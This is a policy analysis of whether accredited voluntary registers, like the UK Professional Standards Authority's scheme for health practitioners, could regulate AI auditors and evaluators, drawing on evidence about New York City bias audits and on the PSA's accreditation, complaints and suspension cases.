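# Accredited voluntary registers as a way to regulate AI auditors and evaluators

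## Who checks the people who check AI systems?

An accredited voluntary register is a public list of practitioners that no one is legally required to join and that an outside oversight body has inspected and approved. In British health care, the Professional Standards Authority accredits such registers for occupations that need no licence. AI auditors and evaluators are in a similar position. Their clients rely on their judgement, their mistakes can hurt people who never hired them, and they need no licence to work in Britain. If AI used this system, professional bodies would list the practitioners who meet their rules, and an overseer would check those bodies.

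Audits and evaluations are two kinds of AI assurance, the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is.

### Auditors and evaluators

An AI auditor is a person or firm that checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. For example, New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial products and publication of the results.

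Such an audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each group's rate by the highest rate gives its "impact ratio", which is 0.8 for the women. US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though only as a rule of thumb. The women's ratio is exactly at that threshold. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. According to the enforcing agency's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), the law also doesn't require employers to act on a bad ratio, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

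An AI evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do, often with no fixed pass mark. Suppose a company is about to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available) and wants to know whether criminals could use it to break into computer networks. An evaluator could build practice networks with planted weaknesses, give the model the software a human intruder would use, and record how many networks it gets into and how much help it needs. Deciding what score would be too high for release is a separate step, which the developer may not have taken yet.

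*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts AI audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. A company's own staff do first-party audits, and its contractors do second-party ones. Third-party audits come from people with no contract with the company, such as the ProPublica journalists who showed that a score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

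In commercial and official usage, "third party" more loosely means any assessor independent of the organisation it assesses, even if that organisation chose and pays the assessor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes such firms, including the "big four" consultancies, as second parties and describes their work as "audits-as-a-service". A reader who sees "third-party audit" on a company's website therefore learns very little about who chose the auditor.

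### Why bad work is hard to spot

To judge the quality of an audit report, a buyer would need the auditor's data and the skill to redo the work, and a buyer who had both would have little need for the auditor.

The public has even less evidence to judge by. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, while bias shows up only across many applications. Dangerous-capability tests are harder to judge, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the evaluator failed to draw it out, and it may not be clear which until a more patient tester succeeds.

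Gerchick and five co-authors spent more than a year collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find and checking the numbers, which buyers rarely do. They found 116 audits from 11 known auditors. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, even though the table listed both figures. At least one audit used applicant scores produced by a random-number generator. The rules allow "test data" when there are too few real records, and the city's guide sets no requirements for what that data should look like.

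Missing data was a bigger problem than bad arithmetic. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the required calculations leave those people out. In the earlier example, there might have been another 50 applicants, besides the 100 men and 100 women, who had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their impact ratio about 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50, the women's rate would be 90 out of 150, or 0.6. Theirs would then be the highest rate, so their ratio would be 1 and the men's would be about 0.83. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group.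 On the milder assumption that the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the share drops to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty to leave off a report's front page.

One auditor in the sample gave tools a "pass", including tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Outsiders can't tell whether employers quietly dropped the tools that failed or the auditor never failed any.

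The regulator did not do much better than the public. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how the city had enforced the law. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, says the city agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. These problems concerned compliance with the law, which overlaps only partly with the quality of the auditing. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the episode is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people can find faults if they have a method and some time, which job applicants lack.

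The rules are partly to blame. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could make different choices on each of these and reach different results on the same tool.

The New York definition of independence excludes anyone who works for the employer or the software vendor, or who has a financial stake in either. But it still lets the employer choose the auditor, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own product. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws lessons for AI from older kinds of auditing, cites clear precedent for auditors being compromised because the audited party chose, paid or employed them. Experiments in other industries have tested how much an auditor's work depends on who pays for it.

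Two early cases in hiring software show how auditors can depend on the companies they audit. The company pymetrics marketed a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" of its screening tool, and researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, hired the audit firm ORCAA. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and anyone who wanted the full report had to accept a non-disclosure agreement. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she could not insist on disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me".

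Reputation should correct some of this, since an auditor known for lenient reports should eventually lose business, but that depends on why clients seek audits. In *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), a set of interviews by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, many assurance providers named reputation as their customers' main reason for seeking assurance. Clients with that motive want a positive report from a respected auditor, so they have reason to avoid both auditors known to be lenient and those who are severe. Reputation also depends on people having information about auditors' work, most of which is secret.

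### The British market

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 jobs and £1.01 billion of gross value added (the sector's contribution to national output) in 2024. Third-party firms, even in the loose sense of the term, make up only a fairly small part of that market.

Certificates in AI assurance existed by September 2025, according to the same document, published that month, but the government found it hard to establish how good they were. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that assesses whether certifiers and testing laboratories are competent. A buyer therefore couldn't be sure that an auditor with a certificate was competent. Training was no better a guide, because research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science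 and AI, found that firms mostly trained their auditors in-house. It also found that outsiders had no clear route into the work.

In interviews a year earlier, the regulators had found that providers lacked even an agreed definition of AI assurance. Some offered light advice on governance, while others examined systems in detail. Many also struggled to get access to the systems they had been hired to check, particularly when the client had bought its AI from another company. For now, the government is responding by helping to build a profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics.

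### The field scan of 2022

It is less clear what the auditors themselves wanted. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the first comprehensive survey of the field, dates from 2022, before general-purpose chatbots became everyday products, so it is best read as a record of views at that time. The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and sent a questionnaire to contacts at every organisation on the list. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had personally worked on an audit, and most of the replies came from the United States.

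Of the auditors, 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Yet everyone whom more than one respondent named as "best in class" had published at least one audit, which suggests that reputation can work in this field when auditors publish their work.

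Auditors also had little power over what clients did with their findings. About 80% had recommended changes that the client never made, and 65% had no commitment from the client to fix problems by a set date.

Of the respondents, 95% thought the law should require audits, but they were much less enthusiastic about regulating auditors. The 75 people who ranked 13 possible measures put formal accreditation of auditors last. This counts against a register, but less than it seems to, because a measure can rank last and still have mild support. Auditors in 2022 could barely persuade companies to accept an audit, so they had more urgent things to ask for. They also had an obvious interest in staying unregulated, even though many complained that their peers were not rigorous.

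"Who Audits the Auditors?" recommended formal evaluation of auditors and, potentially, accreditation, against the views of its respondents. It warned that accreditation could become a rubber stamp and could exclude the journalists, academics and community groups who have exposed harmful systems without permission.

More recent evidence gives little sign that the field has agreed on how to audit AI systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed or conceptualised an audit approach rather than applying an existing one, and together they offered more than 28 approaches. The review covers only one part of the literature, and its searches ended in late 2024. Still, its findings are far from the practice in aviation, which the paper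 uses as a comparison, where independent auditors follow traceable procedures against a common standard.

### From open entry to a licence

Societies have several ways to control who does a job, and most of them don't forbid anyone from doing it. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | Who may work | Who sets the standard | What happens after expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
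| No control | Anyone | Nobody, beyond what each client asks for | There is no body to expel anyone |
| Voluntary register | Anyone | The body that keeps the register | The name comes off the list; the person may keep working |
| Accredited register | Anyone | The register's own body, which must satisfy an outside oversight body | The person also loses the right to display the quality mark, the logo of the accredited scheme, but may keep working |
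| Certification | Anyone, though the law sometimes reserves a job title for certificate holders | The certifying body, often using a published standard | The person loses the certificate and any reserved title, but may keep working |
| Licensing | Only licence holders | A regulator with powers in law | The person must stop; carrying on is illegal |

The categories in the middle of the table overlap more than the rows suggest. A certificate mostly records that someone met a standard when they were examined. A register adds rules of conduct and a way to expel people, and it may require a certificate for entry. An accredited register differs from an ordinary one only in that someone outside the profession has checked that the rules are adequate and that the body running the register enforces them. Without that check, any group of auditors could set up a register and never expel anyone.

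New York City requires employers to have an AI audit, but it neither approves the auditors nor keeps a list of them.

The strongest argument for going straight to licensing is that only a licence requirement takes incompetent or dishonest auditors off the market. Under any weaker form of control, an expelled auditor can still find clients who do not ask questions or who prefer an unsupervised auditor. Dentistry and law do not let expelled practitioners keep working in this way.

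To license AI auditors, a regulator would need an agreed standard of competent work to judge them against, and AI auditing does not have one. In 2022, respondents to the field scan split almost evenly, 47% to 53%, over whether the law should define an audit at all. In 2025, the UK government judged that setting up a regulated industry body straight away might be premature. A broad licensing requirement could also have made ProPublica's uninvited audit illegal. An accredited register would still allow such audits, and its standards could change without a new statute each time the technology changed. But bad auditors may stay in business, and the register can protect people only if someone looks up their auditor.

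Could buyers and the public rely on AI auditors and evaluators who join a register voluntarily, if the register vouches for them and an oversight body vouches for the register?

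## How does an accredited voluntary register work?

Britain's scheme began with a 2011 Department of Health policy paper, *Enabling Excellence*. The government wanted to stop licensing from spreading through health care, and the paper proposed accredited registers instead. By then the law required nearly 1.4 million health and care workers, in 31 occupational groups, to register with a regulator. *Enabling Excellence* put the cost of the existing regulators at more than £200 million a year. The previous government had promised to add groups with another 1.3 million workers, many of them in low-paid support jobs, who would have had to pay a fee to keep working.

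Cost was one of the department's reasons, and another was that a national regulator is too far from most care to prevent harm. A ward manager can see that a care assistant is careless and retrain or dismiss her, whereas a regulator usually learns about her after someone complains. The department also pointed to England's existing safeguards. Inspectors checked most care providers, and a vetting scheme could remove workers who posed a risk to vulnerable people.

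The department admitted that this reasoning works less well for people who work alone. A self-employed practitioner may have no manager or colleagues to notice a problem, and in a limited number of cases a statutory regulator might be the only protection. AI auditors who work for firms have managers, but those managers want to keep their clients, and Britain has no inspectorate for AI audit firms. A register of AI auditors would therefore have fewer other safeguards to support it than a register of care workers has.

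Many unlicensed health occupations already had voluntary registers in 2011. Patients and employers couldn't tell which registers were well run, so the department proposed that an official body should assess them. Joining a register or hiring from one would be optional, but employers could ask for registration in job adverts, and public bodies could favour registered staff when awarding contracts. Ministers would consider licensing another occupation only if there was a compelling case on safety grounds and accredited registers could not manage the risk. The department also wanted the body to stop professions from using their registers to shut out competitors.

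### The PSA's two jobs

Parliament adopted the proposal in the *Health and Social Care Act 2012*. Section 229 added sections 25G, 25H and 25I to the National Health Service Reform and Health Care Professions Act 2002, and came into force on 1 December 2012. The 2012 Act also gave the Council for Healthcare Regulatory Excellence, which oversaw the statutory regulators, its present name, the Professional Standards Authority (PSA).

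The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) still audits the performance of ten statutory regulators, which cover health professionals across the UK and social workers in England. It also accredits registers for roles that anyone may take up. Its *About Accredited Registers* gives acupuncturists, counsellors and hypnotherapists as examples.

The PSA has much weaker powers over accredited registers than over statutory regulators. It reviews the statutory regulators' decisions on whether individual practitioners are fit to practise. In 2009/10, according to the Department of Health, its predecessor reviewed 1,835 final decisions and referred two to the High Court as too lenient. The PSA cannot challenge an accredited register's decisions in this way.

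Under section 25G, the PSA may accredit any voluntary register that applies and meets its criteria, which it must publish. It may charge a fee and review the register periodically. If the register no longer meets the criteria, the PSA may impose conditions on the accreditation, suspend it or remove it. The section does not provide for fines or let the PSA require a register to apply. Section 25H requires the PSA to consult before accrediting a register, and to assess how accreditation is likely to affect practitioners, their employers and the people who use their services.

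The official notes to the *Health and Social Care Act 2012* define a voluntary register as one that no legislation requires people to join in order to use a title, practise a profession or do a particular kind of care work. A register would still count as voluntary if a law required registration only for a specific purpose, such as working as a support assistant in the National Health Service (NHS) in England. So registration can be compulsory for anyone who wants to work for the largest employer in the field without the register becoming a licence.

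The law also limits the PSA to registers of health practitioners across the UK and social care practitioners in England. A register of AI auditors would therefore need a different oversight body unless Parliament changed the PSA's remit.

### The standards of 2026

The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) published its *Standards for Regulators and Accredited Registers* in March 2026, and they took effect for registers on 1 July. These sixteen standards, in six categories, are the first single set for both statutory regulators and accredited registers.

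| Category | Standards | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1–2 | Run itself in the public's interest, manage conflicts of interest and report on its own performance |
| General | 3–4 | Treat people fairly and share information about risks with other bodies |
| Standards and guidance | 5 | Tell practitioners what competent and ethical work requires |
| Education and training | 6–7 | Decide what courses must teach and check that they teach it |
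| Registration | 8–11 | Publish an accurate register, control entry, deal with false claims of registration and check that members remain suitable |
| Concerns | 12–16 | Accept complaints from anyone, investigate them promptly and fairly, and restrict dangerous practitioners |

Accredited registers must also meet a separate standard on eligibility and public interest, which does not apply to the statutory regulators.

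The standards are worded generally. A companion document, the Professional Standards Authority's *Standards for Accredited Registers* (2026), lists the evidence PSA staff look for, although a register may propose another way of meeting a standard. Each entry in the public register should give at least the practitioner's full name, a unique number and the type of qualification, with a link to the practitioner's website where possible. Anyone who looks up an entry must be able to see any restriction on the person's practice, such as a requirement to work under supervision.

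A register checks applicants' identity, qualifications, experience and conduct before admitting them. It may accept experience in place of a standard qualification if it can fairly judge whether the two are equivalent. It must also publish its entry rules and let rejected applicants appeal. Its education standards save it much of the work of assessing applicants, because it can accept graduates of a course it has checked without fully examining each one. British AI assurance firms mostly train their own staff, so an AI register would have few courses to check and would probably have to test applicants itself.

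Accredited registers cover only individuals, while some statutory regulators also register businesses and premises. Buyers of AI audits usually hire a firm, and its report may be the work of several people. An AI register modelled on the health-care scheme would cover those people but not the firm that negotiated the contract and approved the report's final wording.

Practitioners must renew their registration periodically to stay on a register. When they renew, the register considers any convictions or cautions. They also have to show that they have kept their skills up to date, for example through continuing training.

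The first standard includes a rule on conflicts of interest for the people who run the register. They should publish their outside interests, and the register should keep registration separate from running training courses and from its work as a professional body. Otherwise the same people could sell a course, decide it is good enough for entry, and campaign for the members they are supposed to discipline. The rule does not cover a practitioner who depends on a client's money. That is a smaller problem in counselling, where bad work would hurt the client who hired the practitioner. Bad auditing of an employer's hiring software would hurt job applicants, who don't hire the auditor, so an AI register would need a rule on auditors' independence that the health-care standards do not supply.

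A separate standard requires a register to have a published process for dealing with people who use its logo or claim to be members when they are not. The PSA's quality mark is a trademark, and the register signs a licence that controls who may display it.

### The public interest test

The eligibility and public interest standard requires objective evidence that people benefit from the practice, because a register could meet all sixteen standards and still represent a practice that does no good. The register must also identify and manage the risks, including the risk of misleading claims, and the benefits must outweigh the risks that remain. PSA staff rate the evidence on a traffic-light scale.

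| Rating | Evidence of benefit | Risks of the practice | Claims made to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Authoritative bodies have concluded from independent research that the practice helps | Low, and the register's entry requirements can deal with them | Accurate, on the part of the register and most of its practitioners |
| Amber | Some, but mostly secondary evidence or users' own reports | Significant harm is possible, but the register's requirements can reduce it | The register must make corrections within a limited time |
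| Red | Little or none, or an authoritative body advises against the practice | The practice is probably unlawful, for example because of the harm it does | The register has failed to act, and the public may well be misled |

The middle column of the scale has no rating for a lawful but dangerous practice that no entry requirement could make safe. A panel assessing such a practice would have to rely on the general rule that benefits must outweigh risks.

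The PSA does not do its own research into whether treatments work. It relies on bodies such as Cochrane, which reviews medical trials, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance on treatment. For occupations within mainstream NHS care, the evidence usually exists already. AI auditing has no obvious counterpart to these bodies, and someone applying this test to AI auditors would find few independent reviews of whether audits make AI systems safer or fairer.

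### From application to quality mark

An imaginary register of 4,000 counsellors can illustrate the steps. Before it can apply, it must meet the entry conditions in the Professional Standards Authority's *Guidance for Applicants*. It must be a lawful organisation with a published online register, standards for its members, a registration process, a complaints process and a governing body. It must also show that it has told employers, members and related registers about its plans. An established register may complete this stage in a few weeks, while a new one may take years. The PSA then gives the register a two-month window to apply.

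The register can begin by applying for a provisional ruling on the public interest test alone, which costs £1,470 and normally takes four months. It submits one template on benefits and another on risks, with up to 20 supporting documents, and the PSA holds a six-week public consultation. A register that passes can deduct the £1,470 from the £15,602 fee for a full application. If it fails, it loses that money but learns early that a full application would probably be a waste of money.

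A full application normally takes eight months. PSA staff read the register's policies, interview the people who run it and may watch a complaints hearing. They also check a random sample of at least 1% of the entries for accuracy and, if practitioners advertise, a similar sample of their websites for misleading claims.

For a register of 4,000 counsellors, the minimum sample is 40 entries. If 80 entries, or 2% of the register, contained an error such as a missing restriction, a random sample of 40 would miss all 80 more than four times in ten. The PSA can enlarge the sample if it finds a problem, and it also compares the register with published complaint outcomes, which should catch some of the worst errors. Still, a check of this size is likely to expose a badly kept register but can easily miss a few wrong entries in a fairly good one.

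After the accreditation team has assessed a register, a panel of at least two PSA employees from outside that team makes the final decision. The panel must include at least one senior manager and reach a consensus. It can accredit the register, accredit it with conditions, ask for more information or refuse. The register has ten working days to appeal, and three PSA board members who had no part in the decision hear the appeal.

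Accreditation starts when the PSA publishes its report, normally seven weeks after the panel's decision. Once the register signs the trademark licence, its counsellors may put the quality mark on their websites and leaflets. The PSA also adds them to its online search tool, Check a Practitioner.

The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) normally takes on only two full applications and four provisional ones a year. Its *Accredited Registers Business Plan 2026/27* gives the programme a staff of five and forecasts operating costs of £791,000. That figure is not comparable with the £200 million that statutory regulation cost in 2011, because it excludes what the registers themselves spend on checking applicants and investigating complaints.

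### Who pays for the oversight

The Department of Health and Social Care subsidised the programme when it began in 2012, but the registers now pay for it. After its first year, each register pays an annual fee of £11,873 plus £6.45 per practitioner, up to a maximum of £74,300, according to the Professional Standards Authority's *Fees and Payments Guidance 2026-27* (2026). The register of 4,000 counsellors would pay £37,673 a year, or about £9.40 per practitioner. Registers with about 9,700 or more practitioners pay the maximum.

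Small registers pay much more per member than large ones. The 2022 field scan of AI auditing listed 438 people, and a register of that size would pay £14,698, or about £34 per member. A commercial auditor could easily afford that, but the fee depends on much larger professions sharing the PSA's costs. A new oversight body for AI, with perhaps one or two registers to accredit, would have to recover all its costs from them.

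This arrangement has some of the same weakness as an auditor paid by the company it audits. A register that pays the maximum fee supplies more than 9% of the programme's forecast income of £798,000, so the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) has a financial reason to keep it. But a register can't switch to a more lenient accreditor, as a company might switch auditors, because Parliament gave the power to accredit these registers to the PSA alone. It can only leave the scheme. Each register decides every January whether to continue, according to the PSA's *Assessment Year* (2026).

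### Review, suspension and withdrawal

Accreditation normally lasts three years, after which the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) reassesses the register against all the standards and consults the public again. In each of the two years between full assessments, the PSA does a lighter check, in which the register reports changes and supplies figures on applications, members and complaints. The PSA's *Guidance for current Accredited Registers* also provides for audits of complaint files, for example at registers that receive 100 or more complaints a year or have gone five years without such an audit.

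Suppose an audit of the counselling register finds that one official investigated complaints and then sat on the panels that decided them. Under the standards, nobody should decide a case at more than one stage. The PSA would probably impose a condition requiring the register to separate the two roles. The PSA gives registers one to three months to fix higher-risk problems and four to twelve months to fix lower-risk ones.

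Some requirements in the 2026 standards are new. If a register fails to meet one of these before April 2027, the PSA can only issue a recommendation. After that, it can also impose conditions.

The PSA can open a targeted review if a problem can't wait for the next scheduled check. Grounds for a review include an investigation by another regulator, such as the Charity Commission, and evidence of harm that nobody appears to be dealing with. The PSA aims to finish each review within three months.

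If a register misses the deadline for meeting a condition, the PSA usually gives it a second chance by issuing the condition again. If the register still fails without a good reason, a panel can suspend its accreditation. The panel can act sooner if patients are in immediate danger, if the register has run out of money, or if the panel suspects dishonesty that the register has not explained. The PSA publishes the suspension and sets new conditions with a deadline. If the register does not meet them, a panel considers withdrawing accreditation. Except in cases of malpractice, withdrawal usually comes only after these earlier steps.

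If the PSA suspends a register's accreditation, the register and all 4,000 counsellors would usually have to take down the quality mark, including those who had done nothing wrong, so the PSA must weigh the effect on them first. The threat of suspension gives members a reason to care how well their register is run, but the number of people affected may also make the PSA slow to suspend a large register. A register that loses its accreditation can carry on as an ordinary voluntary register with the same members and rules.

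### What happens to a complaint

Suppose a woman complains that her counsellor, who is on the register, pressed her to lend him money. A register may expect people to try to settle minor complaints with the practitioner or employer first, but a complaint this serious should go straight to the register. Its staff assess the danger he poses to other clients and can suspend him from the register while they investigate.

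The register investigates the complaint and presents the case, so the client does not have to prove it herself. The panel that makes the final decision should include lay people and be independent of the register's leadership. The register should tell both sides how the case is going, explain the decision and publish the outcome in line with its publication policy. It should also set rules for who can appeal and on what grounds.

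Now suppose the panel finds against the counsellor but only gives him a warning. The client thinks this is too lenient and writes to the PSA. The PSA can't change the decision or order a new hearing, because section 26 of the 2002 Act bars it from intervening in an individual's case. The one exception lets the PSA investigate particular cases to report on the register's work in general or to recommend changes for future cases.

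Her letter may still have some effect, because the PSA collects feedback about registers at any time. If the letter points to a continuing risk, the PSA can ask the register to respond within 28 days and then open a targeted review. That review might lead the register to change how its panels choose penalties, but her counsellor's warning would stand.

If the panel had expelled him instead, he would have lost his entry and the right to display the quality mark. He would also have trouble joining another accredited register. The Professional Standards Authority's *Accredited Registers Resources* requires registers to accept one another's conduct decisions when the parties, complaint and facts are the same, and the PSA expects no register to admit someone whom another has removed for dishonesty. Registers warn each other about removals through an alert system described in the Academy for Healthcare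 Science's *Accredited Registers Information Sharing Protocol*.

The PSA's policy allows a register to depart from another accredited register's decision in some cases. A finding that someone is a poor counsellor may not matter to a register of massage therapists, if that person also practises massage. A register may also depart from another's decision if accepting it would be unlawful. The RCT's *About registers*, a page from the accredited register of clinical technologists, mentions no exceptions and states that anyone struck off one accredited register cannot join another.

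The expelled man can still see clients, because counselling needs no licence. If the register believes he is dangerous, it can report him to the police or social services, which have powers it lacks.

In 2011, the Department of Health suggested that statutory regulators running voluntary registers could in some cases remove people by an administrative decision, with a panel hearing for those who asked for one. It argued that discipline could be simpler because removal from a voluntary register does less damage to someone's livelihood than removal from a statutory one. This could save a lot of money, and is partly why voluntary registers can be cheaper. The statutory regulator for nurses and midwives spent £19.7 million on handling complaints and disciplining its members in 2009/10, more than half of its budget.

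The expelled counsellor does have to stop claiming to be registered, and a client who looks him up will find he is no longer listed.

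## Have accredited registers protected the public in health care?

The scheme has improved how registers are run, and the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) has published detailed reports on the changes it required. It is much harder to tell whether patients are safer. In May 2026 the health minister Karin Smyth issued a statement backing the scheme's role in protecting the public, according to the PSA's *Accredited Registers Update April-June 2026* (2026). Her claim is about results, but the PSA's main figures count registers, practitioners, checks and conditions. They don't show whether a counsellor on an accredited register is less likely to harm a client than one who isn't.

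Two problems would complicate any comparison of registered and unregistered counsellors. Careful practitioners may be more willing to join a register, so registered counsellors might have better records even if registration changed nothing. Registers also collect complaints, while clients of unregistered counsellors may have nowhere to complain, so registered counsellors could appear to have worse records. A study of AI auditors would have the same problems.

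### How many practitioners the scheme covers

On 31 March 2026 the scheme had 28 registers and about 135,000 practitioners in some 60 occupations, according to the Professional Standards Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The number of practitioners had grown by about 7% in a year and by roughly half since 2020.

Most workers the scheme could cover are still not on an accredited register. The Professional Standards Authority's *The new Standard for Accredited Registers will introduce additional checks* (2021) put the number of health and care roles without statutory regulation at more than two million. If that figure is still about right, accredited registers cover less than 7% of these roles. By comparison, the ten statutory regulators have slightly more than two million registrations in total.

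The overall figure is 7%, but coverage varies widely between occupations. The two million roles include social care jobs in England, and by 2020 the PSA had not accredited any register of social care workers. A register of care workers passed the first stage of assessment in 2025. Therapists are much better represented. Six accredited counselling and psychotherapy registers have about 75,000 therapists (Professional Standards Authority, 2026), more than half of the scheme's total. Their share of all therapists is hard to estimate because an occupation without licences has no complete list of its members.

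### Who looks for the quality mark?

Voluntary schemes in other sectors worked when they had wide coverage, strict requirements and high public awareness, and when employers and other institutions used them. When the Professional Standards Authority reviewed its own scheme in 2020, it admitted in its *Consultation on the future shape of the Accredited Registers programme* that the scheme had not met these conditions. Few people had heard of it, and patients mostly chose practitioners on the recommendation of family and friends. Few employers used it, partly because training standards varied between registers and partly because employers wanted stronger assurance for riskier work.

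The consultation asked whether voluntary registration could protect the public. The Association of Anatomical Pathology Technology (2021), which represents mortuary staff, said it could not, because a voluntary register depends on the wider system recognising and using it. But the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy said in its *PSA Accredited Registers programme consultation* that registration could work if the PSA dealt with problems such as low awareness and inconsistent standards.

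Awareness still looked poor in 2026. The Professional Standards Authority's *Health risk blind spot* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 UK adults who had used a practitioner. Three-quarters wrongly believed that the law regulates therapists and private ultrasound providers. Only 16.5% had used a "verified" source before booking therapy, a private scan or a non-surgical cosmetic treatment. That category includes government-backed registers but may include other sources, so the share who had checked an accredited register could be lower.

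The PSA released these results to launch a publicity campaign, and they don't show how many people recognise the quality mark. They do suggest why so few people look for it, since someone who thinks every therapist already needs a licence has little reason to check a voluntary register. More than half of those surveyed said they would do more research if they thought a service was risky.

The PSA's online search tool, Check a Practitioner, had about 151,000 page views in 2025/26. That is not many for a tool that also covers the statutory regulators, although people can search each register's own website instead.

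Accredited registers may protect the public more through checks by employers than through checks by patients. In September 2026, the Professional Standards Authority (2026) welcomed NHS England guidance that sets registration requirements for people who use psychological job titles in NHS-funded care. The guidance accepts either statutory registration or membership of an accredited register. A hospital that follows it will check the register for its patients, most of whom would not have checked it themselves.

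A register of AI auditors would have fewer buyers to inform than a health care register, and many of them would be companies with lawyers and purchasing departments. But a job applicant who looked up the auditor of an employer's hiring software could not choose a better auditor.

### Conditions and suspensions

The PSA has required every register to improve at least one part of its work before accrediting it, and it often finds more to fix in later checks. In 2025/26 it reviewed 65 conditions that had reached their deadlines. By the end of the year only two conditions were open across the scheme, although the PSA had not yet published the results of three assessments. There were also 118 open recommendations, which registers can decline to follow without losing accreditation. Between April and June 2026 the PSA imposed five more conditions, according to its *Accredited Registers* (2026).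 Three were on Save Face, a register for cosmetic practitioners, and two were on the Human Givens Institute, a psychotherapy body.

These figures are good evidence that registers respond to pressure, but weaker evidence of safer practice, because many conditions require a new policy or procedure. The PSA can quickly check a new complaints policy, but it would need years of cases to learn whether the register now deals with dangerous practitioners any better.

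Enforcement can also be slow. In September 2023 the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) imposed 13 conditions on the UK Association of Humanistic Psychology Practitioners, all due within six months. In July 2024 it found five unmet and gave the association another three or four months. The PSA's *Condition Review* (2025) describes the problems that remained when a panel met in May 2025. The association could not document how it checked its members' websites, and under one of its procedures complainants were still expected to present their own case at a hearing. It had also published its old complaints procedure alongside the new one, and the two contradicted each other.

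The PSA suspended the association's accreditation, and the association left the scheme in July 2025, at least 20 months after the PSA identified the faults. UKAHPP (2025) warned members that they could face a complaint from the PSA if they continued to use the logo, but said that the association itself could still use it because it belonged to the UK Council for Psychotherapy (UKCP), which runs another accredited register.

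### The Society of Homeopaths

The earlier suspension of the Society of Homeopaths did more damage to the scheme's reputation. The PSA accredited the society in 2014 and told it to tighten its rules on advertising. Critics, including Good Thinking, a British group that campaigns against pseudoscience, objected that accreditation lent official credibility to a treatment that doesn't work.

Some of the Society's members practised CEASE ("Complete Elimination of Autistic Spectrum Expression"), a therapy more dangerous than ordinary homeopathy. Good Thinking described it as an anti-vaccine "cure" for autism. The PSA had known about the practice since 2016, according to *Society of Homeopaths*, its report on the Society's later suspension. In 2017/18 it required the Society to ensure that members who used CEASE followed its code of ethics. A year later the Society still let members advertise the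 therapy by its initials, though not by its full name. The PSA recommended that the Society consider whether this misled the public.

The PSA renewed the accreditation in April 2019. In June, Good Thinking asked the High Court to review the decision, arguing that therapists used the PSA's logo as a sign that they were competent, trustworthy and safe. The court allowed the case to proceed in October.

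In February 2020 the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) renewed the accreditation again, on much stricter terms. Its *Society of Homeopaths accreditation renewed subject to Condition* (2020) required the Society to state clearly that members must not practise CEASE, advise on vaccination or offer homeopathy as an alternative to vaccination. The Society also had to report every quarter on its checks of members' websites. Good Thinking withdrew its case in March to give the new terms time to work, so the court never ruled on whether the PSA should have accredited the Society.

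In June the PSA accepted the Society's new position statements. Soon afterwards it learned that the Society's new head of professional standards and safeguarding had posted comments online that appeared to promote anti-vaccination messages and to break the law on cancer advertising. The PSA imposed three more conditions that summer.

In December 2020 a panel decided that the Society had not fully met the two conditions already due, and that it fell short on six of the eleven standards then in force. The Society had checked and approved websites that appeared to promote homeopathy for depression, autism and arthritis. Its register also still listed a practitioner who had resigned in 2017. The PSA suspended the Society's accreditation for 12 months from 11 January 2021.

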